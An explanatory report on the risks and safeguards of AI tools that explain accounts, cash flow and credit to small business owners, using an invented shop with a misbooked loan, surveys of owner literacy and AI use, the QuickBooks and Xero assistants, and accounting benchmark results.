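# Safeguards for AI that explains financial statements to small business owners

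## What the accounts say and where an AI explanation can go wrong

Financial statements are standard reports that show how much a business earned over a period, what it owned and owed at the end, and where its cash came from and went. Lenders and tax offices rely on them. Many small business owners find them hard to read, and some now put their figures into an AI system and ask what they mean, whether the business will run out of cash, or whether a bank would lend to it. They may use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or an assistant inside their bookkeeping software. In this report, an explanation tool is any AI system that puts a business's accounts, cash flow or credit standing into plain language for its owner.

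A wrong answer from an explanation tool usually reads as smoothly as a right one, and most owners have little to check it against. Safeguards can make the tool signal when it is unsure, keep owners from trusting it blindly, or catch its mistakes afterwards. There seems to be no published experiment in which owners read AI explanations of their own accounts, so the evidence on whether these safeguards work comes from studies of accountants, consumers, investors, or owners who asked AI about something else, and it may not apply here.

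### The three statements

The income statement covers a period, usually a month or a year. It begins with sales, subtracts the cost of the goods and the other costs of running the business, and ends with a profit or a loss.

The balance sheet covers a single date. On one side stand the assets, meaning what the business owns: cash, stock, equipment, invoices that customers have yet to pay. On the other stand the liabilities, meaning what it owes, and the owner's equity, which is whatever would remain for the owner after paying every debt. The two sides are equal by definition:

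assets = liabilities + equity

The cash flow statement shows why the bank balance changed during the period. It groups cash flows into operating (customers, suppliers, wages), investing (buying and selling equipment) and financing (loans received or repaid, and money the owner puts in or takes out).

Profit from the income statement increases equity on the balance sheet, and the owner's withdrawals reduce it. The total at the bottom of the cash flow statement equals the change in cash from one balance sheet to the next. Bookkeeping software records every transaction twice. A $500 cash sale, for example, adds $500 to cash and $500 to sales, which raises equity by the same amount. The balance sheet therefore still balances after every entry, even one that puts money in the wrong category.

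Profit and cash differ mostly because of timing. A joiner who finishes a $10,000 kitchen in December and gives the customer sixty days to pay has $10,000 of sales in December but no cash from the job until February. A $30,000 van takes $30,000 out of the bank at once, while the income statement might spread the cost over five years at $6,000 a year. Loans never count as profit, because the business owes the same amount back. They still raise cash, so a business that earns nothing can have a growing bank balance as long as it can keep borrowing. Repaying a loan lowers cash, but only the interest lowers profit, so a profitable business can run out of money making its repayments.

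### A shop with a misbooked loan

An invented shop's books for the year show sales of $520,000, goods costing $300,000 and other operating costs of $180,000, which leaves a profit of $40,000. But whoever keeps the books included a new $40,000 bank loan in the sales figure. The shop also repaid $32,000 of older borrowing during the year. To keep the sums simple, the example ignores interest and tax and assumes that the shop pays and receives everything in cash.

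| | As booked | As it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $520,000 | $480,000 |
| Cost of goods | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Other operating costs | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Profit | $40,000 | $0 |
| Cash from operations | $40,000 | $0 |
| New loan | $0 | $40,000 |
| Loan repayments | −$32,000 | −$32,000 |
| Change in cash | +$8,000 | +$8,000 |
| Change in debt | −$32,000 | +$8,000 |
| Change in equity | +$40,000 | $0 |
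| Debt service coverage ratio | 1.25 | 0 |

The debt service coverage ratio in the bottom row is the cash earned from operations divided by the loan payments due in the same period. At a ratio of 1, a business earns exactly enough to make those payments. The shop earned nothing, made its $32,000 of payments on the old loan from a new $40,000 loan, and had $8,000 of borrowed money left over. Because the books count the new loan as cash earned from operations, they show a ratio of 1.25, as if the shop had earned a quarter more than it needed.

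The two obvious checks don't reveal the mistake. Cash rises by $8,000 in both columns, so the bank balance agrees with the books. The balance sheet also balances in both columns. As booked, assets rise by $8,000, debt falls by $32,000 and equity rises by $40,000. In reality, assets and debt both rise by $8,000 and equity doesn't change. Finding the mistake requires an outside record of what the $40,000 was, such as the loan agreement.

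The difference shows up the following year. If trade stays the same and the business takes out no further loan, an owner who believes the books will expect cash to rise by another $8,000. Instead, it will fall by at least $32,000, and by more once repayments on the new loan begin.

### Where the error gets in

The misbooked loan is an error in the records, so an explanation tool that makes no mistakes of its own will still report a $40,000 profit and a ratio of 1.25. The answer is wrong even though the arithmetic and the definition of the ratio are right. Better models will not fix this unless they also detect that a round $40,000 deposit from a bank is unlikely to be a sale.

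Even after someone corrects the books, the tool can still miscalculate. It might count the new loan as cash available for repayments and divide $40,000 by $32,000, which gives 1.25 again, this time from accurate records. Mixing up periods causes an even larger error. If a shop really did earn $40,000 in the year, dividing that by a single month's payment of $2,667 gives a ratio of 15, which would make a modest borrower look almost free of debt.

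Interpretation means explaining what a number means, and it can go wrong even when the number is correct. For example, an AI might say, "Cash rose by $8,000, so the shop is living within its means." The figure is right, but the conclusion is false because the $8,000 was borrowed. A coverage ratio of 0 can also be misread as a sign that a business has no debt, when it means the business has nothing to cover its debt with.

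A tool might correctly establish that the shop earned nothing and still owes its lenders, then advise the owner to take another loan to meet the payments. That could be sensible for a shop with a large order about to come in, but it would leave most others with the same problem and more debt. Good advice depends on facts that no set of accounts contains, such as whether the main customer is about to leave or how much the owner's household can afford to lose. Advice is therefore much harder to mark as right or wrong than a ratio, and bad advice can also turn out well by luck.

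Omission does not fit neatly into any of these. For example, both claims in the summary "Your cash rose by $8,000 this year and you met every loan payment" are true, but the summary would reassure an owner while leaving out the most important fact, that the shop paid its lenders with borrowed money. A checker who goes through it claim by claim will pass it unless they also know what it should include.

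An error at one stage also carries into later ones, from the records through to the advice, and checking a later stage does not reveal it. Recomputing the ratio from the shop's books gives 1.25 even if the books are wrong, and so does asking a second chatbot to calculate it from the same books.

### Why the owner cannot check

An accountant who looked through the shop's deposits would probably find the loan in minutes, but most small firms have no one like that on staff. BVA BDRC's *SME Finance Monitor Q4 2025 Report* (2026), which draws on 16,729 interviews with UK firms of up to 249 employees, found that only 29% had a trained person in charge of the finances. About 40% produced regular management accounts, which owners draw up during the year to see how the business is doing, and 41% used accounting software. Around three-quarters of these firms have no employees, so in most of them the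 owner handles the finances.

Owners without training may still be able to read their accounts, but their knowledge is harder to measure. The main cross-country attempt to do so is *Navigating the Storm* (2021), a survey of owners by the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose work includes promoting financial education. On average across the participating G20 countries, 27% of owners of firms with up to nine people scored above 80 out of 100, the survey's threshold for high financial literacy, compared with 41% of owners of firms with 10 to 49 people.

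The score behind those figures combines five knowledge questions, nine habits and three attitudes, all weighted equally, according to *Assessing the Relative Financial Literacy Levels of Micro and Small Entrepreneurs* (Daskalakis, 2025). Knowledge therefore makes up less than a third of the score, and the rest is what owners report about themselves. None of the knowledge questions involves reading a financial statement. The closest asks whether an investor who provides equity gets part of the company in return, and fewer than 60% of owners got it right. The OECD describes the questions as fairly basic. Spotting a loan among the sales is surely harder, so the share of owners who could do it may well be lower than these scores suggest, but nobody seems to have measured it.

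*2021 Survey of Small Enterprises' Financial Literacy* (Anghel, Lacuesta and Tagliati, 2021) gives more detailed results for Spain, where owners of firms with fewer than 50 employees answered the same questions. Of these owners, 89% knew that dividends are not loan repayments, and 79.1% understood how the length of a loan affects the interest. Only 53.2% correctly answered the true-or-false question on equity, barely more than the half expected from guessing. More schooling helped on average only if the owner had specific training in business, economics or finance, so a well-educated owner may still be at risk. Close to 50,000 survey emails went out, and 1,120 people finished the survey. People who are comfortable with finance were presumably more willing to answer a central bank's questionnaire about it, in which case owners in general know less than those who responded.

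The firm's accountant is the natural second source, but many owners hear from theirs mainly around deadlines. In Ravical's *AI Impact on UK Accounting Clients*, a survey of 500 UK firms, 42% said their accountant mainly got in touch around deadlines or handled compliance with little other contact. Ravical sells AI software to accountancy firms, so it has an interest in showing that their clients feel neglected. Still, year-end contact is normal for a small firm, and it leaves many months in which the AI tool's explanation of the accounts is the only one the owner has.

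Experience is also an unreliable way to discover the error. The shop's owner will find out when the annual accounts come back, when a lender turns down an application, or when the money runs out. The $8,000 left over from the loan covers three months of the old repayments. By the time it is gone, the owner will have other explanations for the shortage, such as a slow season or a late-paying customer, and may never connect it with the chatbot's answer from the previous spring.

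Errors smaller than $40,000 can also do harm. BVA BDRC found a median profit of £12,000 among UK firms that made a profit and disclosed the amount. One misbooked item of that size would make a typical profitable firm appear only to break even.

### Trusting too much and too little

Overreliance means acting on AI output that is wrong. The shop's owner, told incorrectly that the business made $40,000, might hire an assistant for $30,000 and commit money the business does not have. Many small firms have little cash to absorb such a mistake. BVA BDRC found that 14% of UK firms held no credit balances and another four in ten held less than £5,000.

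Underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Suppose the tool flags the $40,000 deposit as a probable loan, but the owner sees the cash in the bank and dismisses the warning. That owner ends up as badly off as the one who believed a false profit. More often the harm is smaller and harder to notice. An owner pays an accountant to answer a question the tool had already answered correctly, or passes up a loan the business could easily have afforded.

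People rarely notice profit they failed to make, so losses from relying too little on AI are rarely counted. Losses from relying on it too much are easier to notice and report. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a platform for professional services, and covered consumers, not business owners. Respondents could also report only losses that they noticed and blamed on the chatbot.

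How much trust is right depends on the decision. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and *G* the gain the owner forgoes by ignoring it if it is right. Acting beats ignoring when

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*G*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose that hiring the assistant because of a false profit would cost $30,000, and that failing to hire when the profit is real would mean missing out on $3,000. The owner should act only if the answer has less than a one in eleven chance of being wrong. For a question such as which product to put in the window, *L* and *G* may be about equal, in which case a tool that is right slightly more than half the time is worth following.

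The owner can usually ask someone, too. If an accountant charges $500 and would certainly catch the mistake, it is better to check before making the hiring decision once *p* exceeds $500 / $30,000, or about one in sixty. The figures are invented, but when thresholds differ as much as one in sixty and one in two, the same disclaimer under every answer does little good because it cannot be right for both decisions. The owner needs some idea of *p* for the particular answer and can often get it only from the tool, so calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, matters a great deal for this use.

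### How common the practice is

In Ravical's survey, 70% of firms said they "always" or "often" act on an AI tool's advice about money, tax or running the business without checking with their accountant; 29% said "always", and only 5% said rarely or never. *So Long Accountants?* (Clark, 2026) reported the finding in June 2026 as firms acting on the advice before consulting their accountant, and Ravical's *AI-first clients*, an article aimed at accountancy firms, also uses that version. The two versions differ in meaning, since an owner who acts on a chatbot's answer in March and mentions it to the accountant in April has acted before consulting the accountant, but arguably not without checking.

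The survey results also call for caution because the respondents included chief financial officers and finance managers as well as owners, and someone with a finance department is much better placed to judge an answer than a sole trader is. Some of the details are hard to believe. All the firms that had been with their accountant for less than a year were in the "always" or "often" group, which suggests a very small subgroup, and 91% of the whole sample had considered changing accountants in the past twelve months.

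Official statistics make it very unlikely that 70% describes UK small firms in general. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used any AI technology, and that 18% of businesses with ten or more used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Differences in definition explain part of the gap between 28% and 70%, but probably not all of it. Among people in work, including the self-employed, 55% told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses with ten or more employees. An owner who asks a phone app a tax question in the evening may not think of that as the business using AI.

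Starling Bank's *Sole Traders turn to AI for Tax and Accounting Advice* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,000 UK sole traders, a group closer to the small business owners at issue here. One in five regularly used AI for tax and accounting support, and 26% had used it for guidance on Making Tax Digital, the UK scheme that since April 2026 has required many sole traders to keep digital records and report every quarter. Starling also found that 88% trusted AI's advice, but does not make clear whether this refers to all the sole traders or only those who use AI. The bank published the results alongside the launch of its own accounting software, so it too had a product to sell. The one-in-five figure is at least compatible with the official ones, and is probably the best available estimate of regular use among the smallest UK businesses.

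General surveys of AI use vary just as widely. Simply Business found that 47% of UK small businesses use AI tools, while SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports 21% from a different survey. Much of the difference is probably because the lower figure counts only regular users.

US estimates show a similar spread. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) reports that 46% of small firms with employees did. The Federal Reserve Banks asked whether the business or any of its employees used AI for work, counted AI features in existing software, and surveyed volunteers instead of a random sample. The Census Bureau asks about a two-week period and aims to represent all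 employers, although only around 10% of the firms it contacted replied.

Neither the Federal Reserve Banks' survey nor the Census Bureau's asks firms whether they use AI to read accounts. The nearest category in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey is "planning or analysis", which covers much more than financial statements. It was selected by 51% of AI users, or roughly 23% of all firms surveyed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common uses among AI-using firms in the Census Bureau's data were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Finance was not among the top three. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 46% of AI users named accuracy as a challenge.

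Surveys of use don't measure how often the advice is wrong. News in the Channel's *Ravical* describes an earlier Ravical poll of 500 senior people at UK accountancy firms. More than half of the firms had needed to correct inaccurate advice that clients got from ChatGPT. The poll counts a firm after a single correction, even if it has several hundred clients, so the result gives no error rate. It also misses mistakes that never reached an accountant.

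## What QuickBooks, Xero and general chatbots offer owners

QuickBooks, bookkeeping software from the US company Intuit, has an AI assistant called Intuit Intelligence, formerly Intuit Assist. Its rival Xero has one called JAX, short for "Just Ask Xero". By late 2026 both companies also let owners connect their books to outside chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude.

### Can I afford to hire?

Suppose the owner of the shop with the misbooked loan asks whether the business can afford an assistant at $30,000 a year. The books show a profit of $40,000 but only $8,000 in cash after $32,000 of loan repayments, so the wage would put the shop $22,000 short. A tool that reads only the income statement will probably answer yes, because the profit exceeds the wage by $10,000. One that also reads the loan payments should answer no, even before anyone notices that the books are wrong.

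In QuickBooks, the owner types the question into a chat box. The assistant uses the company's own records, so the owner doesn't have to upload them. According to Intuit, it can also use outside data and files that the owner adds to the chat. One of Intuit's sample questions is "Can I afford payroll next week?" That is easier to answer than the shop owner's question about hiring someone, which requires a forecast covering months rather than little more than the bank balance and the bills due within days.

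Intuit says, "We don't use GenAI to calculate the numbers in QuickBooks." A language model composes its answer piece by piece and can get a sum wrong, while ordinary code adds up the same way every time. *Intuit learned to build AI agents for finance the hard way*, a press article, describes a system that answers financial questions by querying the business's actual data. Intuit's statement clearly covers the totals in its reports, but it is less clear whether it covers a figure that exists only in a chat reply, such as the cash left after paying an employee's wages for six months. The language model presumably also chooses which accounts and months to include, and if it chooses the wrong ones, the answer will be wrong even if code does the arithmetic correctly.

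JAX reads whatever the user's role in Xero permits, adds public information from the web, and answers with text, charts and tables. Xero's product page, *Unlock critical insights and get more done with JAX*, does not specify whether code or a language model does the calculations. The closest example to the hiring question is in Xero's *Accountable Intelligence* (2026), where an adviser asks whether a client can afford a delivery van. JAX works out current transport spending, warns that paying cash would leave the business short because of seasonal orders and payroll, and compares a loan with a lease. An answer like that would help the shop's owner because it goes beyond profit to cash. But the passage begins with the word "Imagine", so it describes what Xero has in mind and isn't evidence that JAX has done this for anyone.

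The length of Xero's cash flow forecast depends on the subscription. In Australia in mid-2026, it was 60 days on the A$75 monthly plan, 90 days at A$100 and 180 days at A$130. The longest forecast covers only half of the assistant's first year.

An income statement doesn't show loan repayments, so a general chatbot given only that export can reach the right answer only by asking for them. A connected chatbot has access to more data. Anthropic's *Xero*, the page for linking Xero to Claude, lists 20 tools, including some that fetch the profit and loss, the cash position and the bank transactions. None fetches a forecast or the payroll, so Claude would have to build the forecast itself. It would also have to find the loan repayments among the bank transactions. For QuickBooks users, Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin* describes a ready-made payroll routine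 that ranks overdue invoices and forecasts cash for 30 days, which helps an owner plan for the next payday but is little help in planning for a year's wages.

ChatGPT can produce a cash flow statement and a balance sheet as well as an income statement, according to OpenAI's *Intuit QuickBooks*, so an owner should at least be able to see the repayments. A chatbot may calculate figures by running code or write them directly as text, and an owner may not notice which.

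Owners can also ask these chatbots about borrowing. Insightful Accountant's *Intuit Announces Expansion of Claude and ChatGPT Connectivity* reports that the QuickBooks connection now compares loan terms with data based on the top 10% of similar QuickBooks businesses. A shop that earned nothing last year is unlikely to be offered the terms those businesses get.

### Safeguards for entries and safeguards for answers

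QuickBooks and Xero both document safeguards, but nearly all of them protect the entries in the books rather than the explanations their assistants give in chat.

Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* describes a "ready to post" group of transactions for which the software assigns high confidence to its suggested category, customer or supplier. The owner can change the suggestions or post the whole group with one click. Some entries skip this step. The software automatically matches payroll payments and bills that went through QuickBooks' own services, then notifies the owner. Automatic entries carry a badge reading RULE or AUTO. Intuit promises accountants that the agent "will never post anything without your knowledge". This is consistent with the help page, but a quick reader might take it to mean approval before posting, which is a stronger safeguard than notice afterwards.

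Xero goes further in automating the bank records. According to Xero, JAX reconciles transactions by itself when its confidence is high, using the owner's past entries and similar anonymised transactions from other businesses. The "Reconciled" page then shows whether JAX handled each one by match, rule, memory or prediction. These labels may be more useful than "high confidence" because an owner who is short of time can check the predictions first. Users can edit or undo the entries, as CFOtech UK reports, and can switch the automation off for each bank account. QuickBooks is less flexible here because Intuit offers no way to turn off individual AI features.

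When an adviser posted the request *Auto Bank Rec* on Xero's ideas forum, Xero's page had no way to mark an entry as reviewed. The adviser argued that JAX will make mistakes however good it gets, and that somebody has to take responsibility for what goes into the books. Without such a mark, an owner and an accountant who share the books can each assume that the other has checked an entry.

| Safeguard | QuickBooks | Xero | Connected chatbot |
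|---|---|---|---|
| From a figure to its source | Report analysis gives the likely cause of an odd figure | Bank line and book entry side by side | Claude links back to Xero |
| Confidence | "Ready to post" group | Only "high confidence" items automated; method shown | None documented |
| Approval | One click for a whole group; some entries automatic | None for automated items | Claude shows a preview before sending anything from QuickBooks |
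| Undo | Changes before posting | Edit or undo afterwards | Not needed with Xero, where Claude can only read |
| Activity record | Feed and badges | "Reconciled" page | None documented |
| Human help | QuickBooks experts, possibly for a fee | The owner's own adviser | None documented |

The preview matters more now that Intuit lets linked chatbots do more than read data. According to Anthropic's *Intuit QuickBooks*, Claude can create and send invoices once the owner confirms, but it can only read payroll and loan information. Anthropic also warns that it cannot verify that connectors work as intended.

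Neither Intuit nor Xero appears to document a confidence label on chat answers. QuickBooks puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer so that owners can send Intuit their opinion of it, but these don't indicate whether the answer was right.

### Xero's "Accountable Intelligence"

Xero gave its approach this name in March 2026. The company promises that JAX will show the work behind every answer and leave a visible audit trail. It also promises that automation will handle routine tasks and flag exceptions, while people make the decisions and stay accountable for the results.

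A subscriber can check some of this in an afternoon, including whether the "Reconciled" page gives a method for each entry and whether chat answers come with figures that match the reports. In *JAX*, a post on the same forum, a customer named Sean asked for every account with no transactions since the start of 2025 and found that JAX could not retrieve enough data. This limitation was at least visible, which is better than an incomplete list that looks complete.

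Xero describes JAX as "grounded in truth rather than guesswork", but an owner cannot tell whether the explanation on the screen reflects how the system reached its answer, how high "high confidence" is, or what share of the automatic entries are wrong. Xero also says a control system called JAX Assure gives JAX fewer "hallucinations", or invented content, than tools that rely only on language models, but testing this would require error rates for both. Early users could not easily publish their own findings, because Xero made testers of the 2025 trial version agree not to comment on it in public.

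Several of the figures and features in Xero's publicity are still plans. Xero calls automating over 90% of routine reconciliation tasks a "vision", and the figure of more than 80% of bank lines that CFOtech UK reports is an internal goal. Reaching either figure would not show that the entries were correct. The feature closest to the hiring question would suggest steps such as delaying bills to protect payroll, but Bacudo (2026) reported in *Xero adds AI tools to JAX for small business finance* that it had not yet been released in July 2026. In *JAX, your AI financial superagent*, Xero cautions beside a video about JAX that future features may differ and that nobody should base a purchase on the video.

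### What the owner agrees to

Intuit introduces its AI assistant with the slogan "Ask once, know instantly, act confidently." But on another help page, it tells owners not to base important business or financial decisions solely on its AI's answers. That warning surely applies to a shop with $8,000 to spare that is deciding whether to hire an assistant.

Intuit's *U.S. Terms of Service* (2026) is consistent with the company's help page rather than its slogan. It states that digital assistants may produce output that is inaccurate or unsuited to the user's situation, and that users are solely responsible for what they do as a result. Intuit does not guarantee accuracy and, unless it specifically discloses otherwise, does not provide financial or accounting advice. It limits its total liability to the past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, and excludes lost profits.

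Xero's *Terms of use* (2026), updated in October, mention neither JAX nor AI, but their general clauses still apply. Users must verify any information they rely on for legal, tax and compliance purposes, and Xero's information is no substitute for professional advice. Liability is capped at 12 months of subscription fees, which is A$900 at full price on the A$75 plan. The current terms contain no warning as specific as the one in the 2025 trial terms, which required testers to check every output and not to rely on any of them for accounting or financial advice.

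Both companies say that some legal rights override these limits. Both also disclose that outside firms may pay them in connection with products offered to users. Xero gives the example of an owner who applies for a loan using Xero data. Such payments give a software company some reason to present borrowing as the solution to a cash shortage, though the terms don't show that either assistant does so.

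### What Intuit's survey says about trust

Intuit's *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) draws on 34,364 survey responses from owners and senior executives in the US, Canada, the UK and Australia, collected in seven quarterly waves up to January 2026. It reports no question on whether owners trust AI with their books.

The closest question asked what had put firms off using AI, or using it more. In the US, 36% chose privacy or security, 28% a lack of knowledge about what AI can do, and 26% possible bias or errors. Intuit treats all three as worry about what happens when AI gets something wrong. That seems too broad, because an owner who doesn't want strangers to see the payroll may still trust the AI's arithmetic.

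In January 2026, 35% of US firms that used AI used it for bookkeeping, which put bookkeeping among the top three tasks for the first time. Intuit thinks this is probably because everyday software already has AI built in. If so, many of these owners got the AI through a software update and never decided to trust it.

The sample also leans towards AI users. Some respondents were Intuit customers, and 77% of US respondents used AI at least monthly, roughly four times the Census Bureau's figure. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap, but firms wary of AI are probably still underrepresented.

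### Is a tool safer inside the ledger?

Intuit, which makes QuickBooks, and Xero both argue that an assistant built on the ledger, the full record of a business's transactions, is safer than a general chatbot. In a comparison table, Intuit says its assistant uses live data, monitors for problems before the owner asks and runs accuracy checks in the background, while general-purpose AI has "no native audit trails" and relies on manual checks. In Xero's statement to a US House committee, Thomas (2026) likewise presents JAX, the company's assistant, as AI built into the platform.

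An exported report can be out of date or cover the wrong period, and it hides the detail. In the shop's income statement, the $40,000 loan is included in a single sales figure, so a chatbot given only that statement cannot find it. A tool inside the ledger can read the original entry, which shows a round deposit from a bank. QuickBooks can search the income statement and balance sheet for accounting problems, and Intuit lists items in the wrong category among the top issues the search can find. The search doesn't cover every account, though, and Intuit calls it a "supplemental review". The owner also has to know to run it.

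Intuit's comparison is less convincing when the chatbot is connected to QuickBooks, because it can then read the same live books. On the same page, Intuit invites owners to connect QuickBooks to ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini. It also reports that finance professionals preferred its assistant to a general-purpose AI by nearly two to one. But that preference may not hold for owners, and it doesn't show that the assistant's answers were correct.

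The main objection is that an explanation based on a wrong ledger repeats the ledger's errors. Suppose the shop has only the $8,000 in the bank, trades evenly through the year and hires the assistant at $2,500 a month. According to the books, it earns $3,333 a month and repays $2,667, so with the new wage its cash falls by about $1,833 a month and lasts a little over four months. In reality it earns nothing, so its cash falls by $5,167 a month and runs out in under seven weeks. Even with correct arithmetic, a 90-day forecast from the ledger would show money in the bank throughout.

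If bookkeeping software wrongly suggested categorizing the loan as sales, an assistant from the same company may well miss the mistake for the same reason when it explains the resulting profit. JAX also learns from how the owner has handled earlier transactions. If nobody corrects the first loan, JAX may categorize the next one as sales too, this time with high confidence.

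## Accuracy tests of AI on accounting work

Since 2025, several companies have tested AI models on bookkeeping and accounting work, and their headline results seem to conflict. In one 2026 test, no model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on every attempt. In another that year, five models beat human accountants.

Most of these tests measure whether AI can do an accountant's work, such as matching the books to a bank statement or choosing the right category for a payment. None of them involve showing the AI's answers to small business owners. The results still matter for explanation tools because AI now makes some of the entries in the books, and errors in the books carry over into the explanation.

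### Eight attempts at every task

The most detailed test is APEX-Accounting, released in July 2026. Mercor, which sells expert-written data for training and testing AI, built it with Ramp, a finance software company. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes ten invented companies, each with a ledger, spreadsheets and PDFs as they stood at the end of a month. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks for these companies and planted contradictions in the files. A typical request is short and doesn't specify a method, and the model has to find the seven or eight files it needs.

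The experts also wrote a marking scheme for each task, averaging about 14 yes-or-no criteria. Another AI model did the marking. On a sample of 1,687 criteria, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 97% of the time.

Nine models attempted every task eight times. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Criteria met | Fully correct in a single run | Fully correct at least once in eight | Fully correct all eight times |
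|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0% |

The first column gives partial credit, so an answer that meets 13 of 14 criteria scores 93%. The other columns count the same answer as a failure. The last two measures are called Pass@8 and Pass^8. Pass@8 is the share of tasks that a model got completely right in at least one of eight runs, which indicates what it can do at its best. Pass^8 is the share it got completely right in all eight, which indicates how reliable it is.

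An owner doesn't get the benefit of Pass@8, because picking the correct run out of eight requires the marking scheme. Claude Fable 5 fully solved about 32 of the 160 tasks at least once in eight runs. On those 32 tasks, it was right in about 47% of runs (its single-run score of 9.5% divided by its Pass@8 score of 20.1%), and it solved only three of them every time. So even when a question is within the model's ability, an owner who asks once has slightly less than an even chance of a fully correct answer, and can't tell whether they got one.

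Pass^8 is a strict measure, though. A tool that is right 90% of the time on a given question will get it right eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The single-run column is therefore closer than the 2.6% to the chance that an owner's single question gets a correct answer. But an owner who asks a 90% reliable tool the same kind of question every month has only a 28% chance of getting through the year without a wrong answer.

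An owner can catch inconsistent answers by asking the tool the same question again. If the tool is right half the time, two attempts will often disagree, and the owner then knows to call an accountant. Asking again doesn't help when the mistake is in the books, as with the shop's misbooked loan.

### Where the models went wrong

To find out why models failed, Benchek and colleagues had an AI model sort 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models into categories that accounting experts had helped define. Of these, 53 failed because of faulty reasoning, ten because the model didn't find the right information, eight because it didn't follow the request, and three because it planned poorly.

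None of the 74 was labelled an arithmetic mistake, presumably because the models could run code. The safeguard Intuit describes for QuickBooks, letting ordinary code do the sums, therefore protects against a kind of error that barely appears here. The models usually failed by applying the wrong rule to correct figures. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In seven runs, a model worked something out correctly and later dropped or contradicted it.

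One of the published sample tasks closely resembles the shop's problem. An invented law firm pays some costs for its clients and expects to be repaid, so it should record those costs as an asset. It had instead booked $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an expense, which made its profit look $23,500 too low. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the two records of client costs, found that both showed zero, and reported that no dollar amounts in the books needed to change. The records agreed because the fees were missing from both, as with the shop's loan. Muse Spark 1.1 met 11 of the 24 criteria and missed the one mistake that the task was about.

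Scores did not differ much between types of task. Claude Fable 5 met 59.4% of the criteria on reconciliation, 58.6% on entering transactions and 56.8% on variance analysis (explaining why results differ from the budget or an earlier period). Its lowest score was 51.0%, on schedules and accruals, where the model has to work out which period each cost belongs to. Variance analysis is the task closest to what an owner would ask an explanation tool ("Why did I make less than last year?"). The top three models met between 50% and 57% of the variance analysis criteria, so their explanations left out or got wrong nearly half of what the experts wanted.

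### Reasons to read the scores with care

APEX-Accounting is hard by design. The team began with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models did well overall, and kept the ten companies where three of those models scored lowest. An owner's question about a single income statement is probably easier than these tasks, but the owner's records may be in a worse state, and no accountant will have phrased the question.

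The team also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for more information. This made automatic marking easier, but the test no longer measures the skill an owner may need most. When an owner asks whether the shop can afford an assistant, the AI should probably first ask about the $40,000 deposit.

A larger budget can also raise a model's score. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with a budget of $50, of which it spent about $32 on average. An owner on a monthly subscription presumably gets far less than $32 of computing per question. Muse Spark 1.1 was much less sensitive to the budget and met 47.2% of the criteria at $1.

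Mercor and Ramp both have a commercial interest in the test. Mercor licenses training data, which is worth more if models still have weaknesses. Ramp sells Stack, an AI platform for accountants, and *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test builds on a system Ramp developed while making Stack. To its credit, the paper also reports a result that does little for Ramp's marketing. Running the models in a setup modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points, although this setup lacked many of Stack's features.

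### Newer models and human scores

The scores have risen quickly. In late November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Gemini 4 Argon in first place with 71.5% of criteria met, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with July's 56.4% because the test now has 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four runs instead of three, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try, and that the gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time widens with each attempt.

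The new rules also penalise "scattergunning", or giving several possible answers to one question. Mercor (2026), writing about its related test of banking, law and consulting work, acknowledges that models do this when information is missing and that it is sometimes arguably correct, but argues that a professional usually has to pick one answer. That makes sense for an accountant who has to file something, but an owner whose books don't show whether $40,000 was a sale or a loan is better off seeing both possibilities. A model tuned to do well on this leaderboard might learn to give that owner only one.

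Human scores depend heavily on who is tested. As a quality check, Benchek and colleagues had independent experts solve 20 of the tasks from scratch, and their answers matched the marking schemes on 273 of 276 criteria, or about 99%. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026), a researcher at Mercor, hired 12 licensed junior accountants to do simplified versions of APEX tasks. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes.

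The best models are now more accurate than a junior accountant on short, clearly specified tasks, but they still fall well short of an expert on long tasks with conflicting files. For many owners, the alternative to the AI would be a junior accountant or nobody.

### Errors that build up over a year

Each APEX task starts from a fresh set of files, so a mistake in one task cannot affect the next. In real books, mistakes can carry forward because each month opens with the previous month's closing balances.

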